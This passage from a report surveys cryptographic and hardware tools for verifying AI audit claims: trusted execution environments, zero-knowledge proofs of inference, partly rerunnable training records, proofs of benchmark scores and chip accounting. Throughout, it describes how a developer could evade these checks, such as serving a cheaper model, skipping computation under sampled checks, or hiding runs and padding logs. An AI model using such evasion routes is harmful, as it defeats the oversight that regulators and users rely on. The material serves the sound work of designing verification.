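| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxicity rate | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead relative to a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the difference between the TEE and the GPU comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on a GPU with its own TEE. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites smaller overheads for a TEE on an Nvidia H100, which lost 2.9% of its throughput when serving 64 requests at once and 15.4% when serving one.

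The signed MMLU score was 7.5 points below the 16-bit model's, partly because of the lower precision. The signature from the first step proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. A reader who wanted the 16-bit model's score would still need a separate test.

The prototype's threat model includes attackers who intercept network traffic, control the host computer or copy its memory. It excludes attacks that only stop the service, and it requires everyone to trust the hardware's maker, Amazon. That could be a problem when testing an Anthropic model, because Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models. Running the test on several makers' hardware would let readers choose whose signature to trust, but a flaw in any one TEE could leak the weights or the questions.

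Physical attacks are a greater concern. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that TEEs typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia explicitly excludes such attacks from its H100 protection. This gap may be acceptable to a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but in an audit, the company under examination may own the building, employ the guards and have months of unsupervised access to the chips.

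### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a computation is correct without revealing anything else about the private inputs, and it doesn't require a trusted chip.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. The two always match if the claim is true. If it is false, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, they match with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for the prime that one recent system uses. For matrices with n rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check about 3n².

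Modern proofs extend this idea to the whole model. The developer commits to the weights and intermediate results, then answers random challenges about them. Because it commits first, it cannot tailor a false result to the challenges. The developer usually derives the challenges from a hash of the commitments, so it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. It hides the weights by masking its answers with random numbers, chosen so that the verifier's equations still hold.

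The main obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a seven-billion-parameter model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much more capable system. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and later prove that a response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, among other uses.

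FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second in batches of 1,024-token passages, and that each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song explains that this is relative to the time an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text.

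By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the passage. That could be enough to check a multiple-choice answer but not an essay. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, which many products use to choose among likely tokens.

Proofs need exact arithmetic, but chips normally run models with rounded numbers, so FlashProve and Solberg's own system, Sable, prove the output of an integer version of the model. FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit model had different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's integer version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B differed at 13.7% of positions and scored 81.8% on MMLU, down from 83.2%. Unless the developer also serves the integer version, the proof covers a model that is similar but not identical to the one people use.

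Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them for checking. Its security depends on an assumption about how internal values differ between models, which is easier to doubt than the assumptions behind standard cryptography. Song checks a random sample of the ordinary computation, so the developer does not need an integer version of the model. With the default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Auditors would call this a tolerable misstatement of 50%. Lowering it to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times as much work.

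### Training records that a verifier can partly rerun

Proving an entire large training run would cost far too much, but a verifier can rerun random parts of it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. It works as follows:

1. The cloud company publishes a hash of the starting model, and the customer supplies the data and the training settings.
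2. During training, the company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. It saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses blocks at random. A TEE checks the saved values against the hashes, reruns those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

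Each block is small enough for a TEE on an ordinary processor, so the training can run at full speed on unprotected chips. The weights stay with the company. The same method can check a model's answers after training.

How much checking this takes depends on how much of the training was computed wrongly. The training of a 32-layer model over 3,000 steps could be divided into 8,000 blocks, each covering four layers and three steps. If the company computed 1% of the blocks wrongly, rerunning 300 at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong block, and would repeat less than 4% of the original computation. But if the company tampered with only three steps, making eight blocks wrong, the chance would be about 26%.

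In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the verifier uses sealed records of the model's loss and the size of each update to choose which blocks of training to check. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% for training runs with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the trainer skipped updates in a way that did not look suspicious.

Similar records could support a training compute figure. The committed steps would show how many tokens the model trained on, and rerunning a sample of them would test whether the training happened. But fine-tuning for a customer is easier to verify, since the customer knows which data and settings to expect. *AViD Workshop 2026* still lists evidence for the amount of training compute as a direction for future research.

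### Proving a benchmark score

Proving a benchmark score is a more realistic use today. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model answers 71% of an auditor's 500 multiple-choice questions correctly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a suitable protocol. The developer and the auditor agree on the model's architecture, and the auditor fixes the scoring rule. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions. The developer then runs the model and proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights give 355 correct answers.

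This order prevents the developer from training the model on those questions. It would not help with a public test, which the model might have seen months earlier.

The cost seems manageable. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model. Even if every question were that long, 500 proofs would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. Sable would be a poor choice for a model with secret weights, because it is not zero-knowledge and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak them. A zero-knowledge system could cost more than Sable and still cost far less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit. A test of AI agents would be much harder to prove, because an agent may read hundreds of thousands of tokens, while Sable's longest tests used 16,384. A proof about the model also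 does not show that the websites and tools the agent used gave genuine results.

If the proof is valid, the committed weights produced those answers to those questions, and applying the agreed rule to the answers gives 71%. The practitioner does not have to trust the developer's log or arithmetic. The proof does not settle three other matters.

The developer could prove the score of one model and serve another, so users need evidence of which model produced the responses they receive. Song's system takes about 103 times as long to prove a response as to generate it, so proving even 1% of responses would roughly double the computing needed. Proving a random 1% can still be useful if the provider commits to every response before learning which ones to prove. With 10,000 responses, this check would have a 99% chance of exposing a provider that used a cheaper model for 5% of them, but only a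 10% chance if the provider did so for 0.1%. Users would also need to know about any system prompt or filter around the model.

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype on its production systems to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the goal of tying outputs to specific weights "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could provide the same assurance. These checks help Anthropic detect tampering by insiders or attackers, but customers cannot rely on them to detect whether Anthropic itself has swapped the weights unless an outsider can check the signatures and knows which weights they refer to.

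A valid proof for one model does not by itself show whether the developer left out other runs. Meta could have committed to each of its 27 private variants of Llama 4 and published a valid proof for the best one. In the protocol with secret questions, the auditor would notice a request for 27 tests, but with a public benchmark the developer could run the other 26 without the auditor.

**Whether the test measures what it claims.** A cryptographic proof can confirm that a model's answers matched an answer key even if the key is wrong. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from the result to the claim. A proof can fix the first problem but not the second. For example, a developer could prove that its model scored 71% on questions about biology, but that score might be weak evidence of whether the model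 could help someone make a weapon.

### Technical records and the audit assertions

These tools are useful for different assertions, as the table shows for benchmark scores and training compute.

| Mechanism | Assertions it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated commitment | Cut-off, and later changes to any record | Whether the record was true or complete when the developer made it |
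| Test in a TEE | Occurrence and accuracy of that test | Tests outside the TEE |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Occurrence and accuracy of the stated computation | Any other computation |
| Partly rerun training record | Occurrence and accuracy of the recorded steps; sometimes classification | Runs with no record |
| Chip inventory, network monitoring and power data | Completeness | Work on chips that the verifier does not know about |

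None of the first four mechanisms can show that a record is complete, because the developer decides what to put into it. More proofs do not solve this, because proving that a computation took place only establishes a minimum amount of compute, and a developer has to establish a maximum to show that it stayed below a legal threshold.

To detect work missing from a developer's records, a practitioner needs to account for the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft proposal, would place taps on data-centre networks to capture traffic between machines. The developer would commit to records of its work, and verifiers would rerun random samples in an isolated facility. Large training runs normally require chips to exchange a lot of data, so heavy traffic with no matching record would need an explanation. The draft also suggests checking the contents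 of chips' memory, which could make it harder to hide a job. FAR.AI's report adds power sensors, which reveal less about the developer's methods but also give less precise information about the chips' activity.

Commitments make this accounting harder to falsify. In the earlier example, the developer with 10 million unexplained chip-hours could invent maintenance jobs to fill the gap after a practitioner asked about it. If the developer had sent out a hash of its log every night, the practitioner could detect any jobs added to past logs. But the practitioner would still have to establish how many chips the developer had.

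### Secrecy, cost and maturity

Developers have a good reason to support these tools, which let them show that a figure is right without revealing trade secrets. Auditors could also keep their tests secret, which matters if a test about weapons contains classified information. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes efforts to give both sides this confidentiality in outside evaluations.

The tools could also narrow the dispute over Anthropic's redactions. The company could make a cryptographic commitment to its private benchmark scores and prove that METR's published formula, applied to them, gives a growth ratio of 1.9. Readers could then check the calculation without seeing the scores. They would still need evidence that the scores were right, and no proof could settle how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

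An auditor with inside access may not need advanced cryptography. They can check that the model's hash matches the commitment and run the test again, using roughly the same compute as an ordinary run. Song describes TOPLOC, a method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and lets a verifier who has the weights check an answer by processing it once. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when readers trust neither the developer nor the auditor, or when a developer refuses to give anyone access to the weights.

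Sceptics are right that the tools are immature. In practice, TEEs cannot yet hold the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Solberg notes that FlashProve's designers verified its protocol with the proof checker Lean but only tested the programs that implement it, so a bug in the code could still undermine a proof. Song's system depends on several unproven assumptions. Constantin (2026) describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

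According to noze, ordinary logs are still the main evidence available for models in commercial use. Amazon's Bedrock service leaves its log of model requests off by default. Turning on the log and sending its hash to an outside party every night would take very few resources compared with producing a proof for each response.
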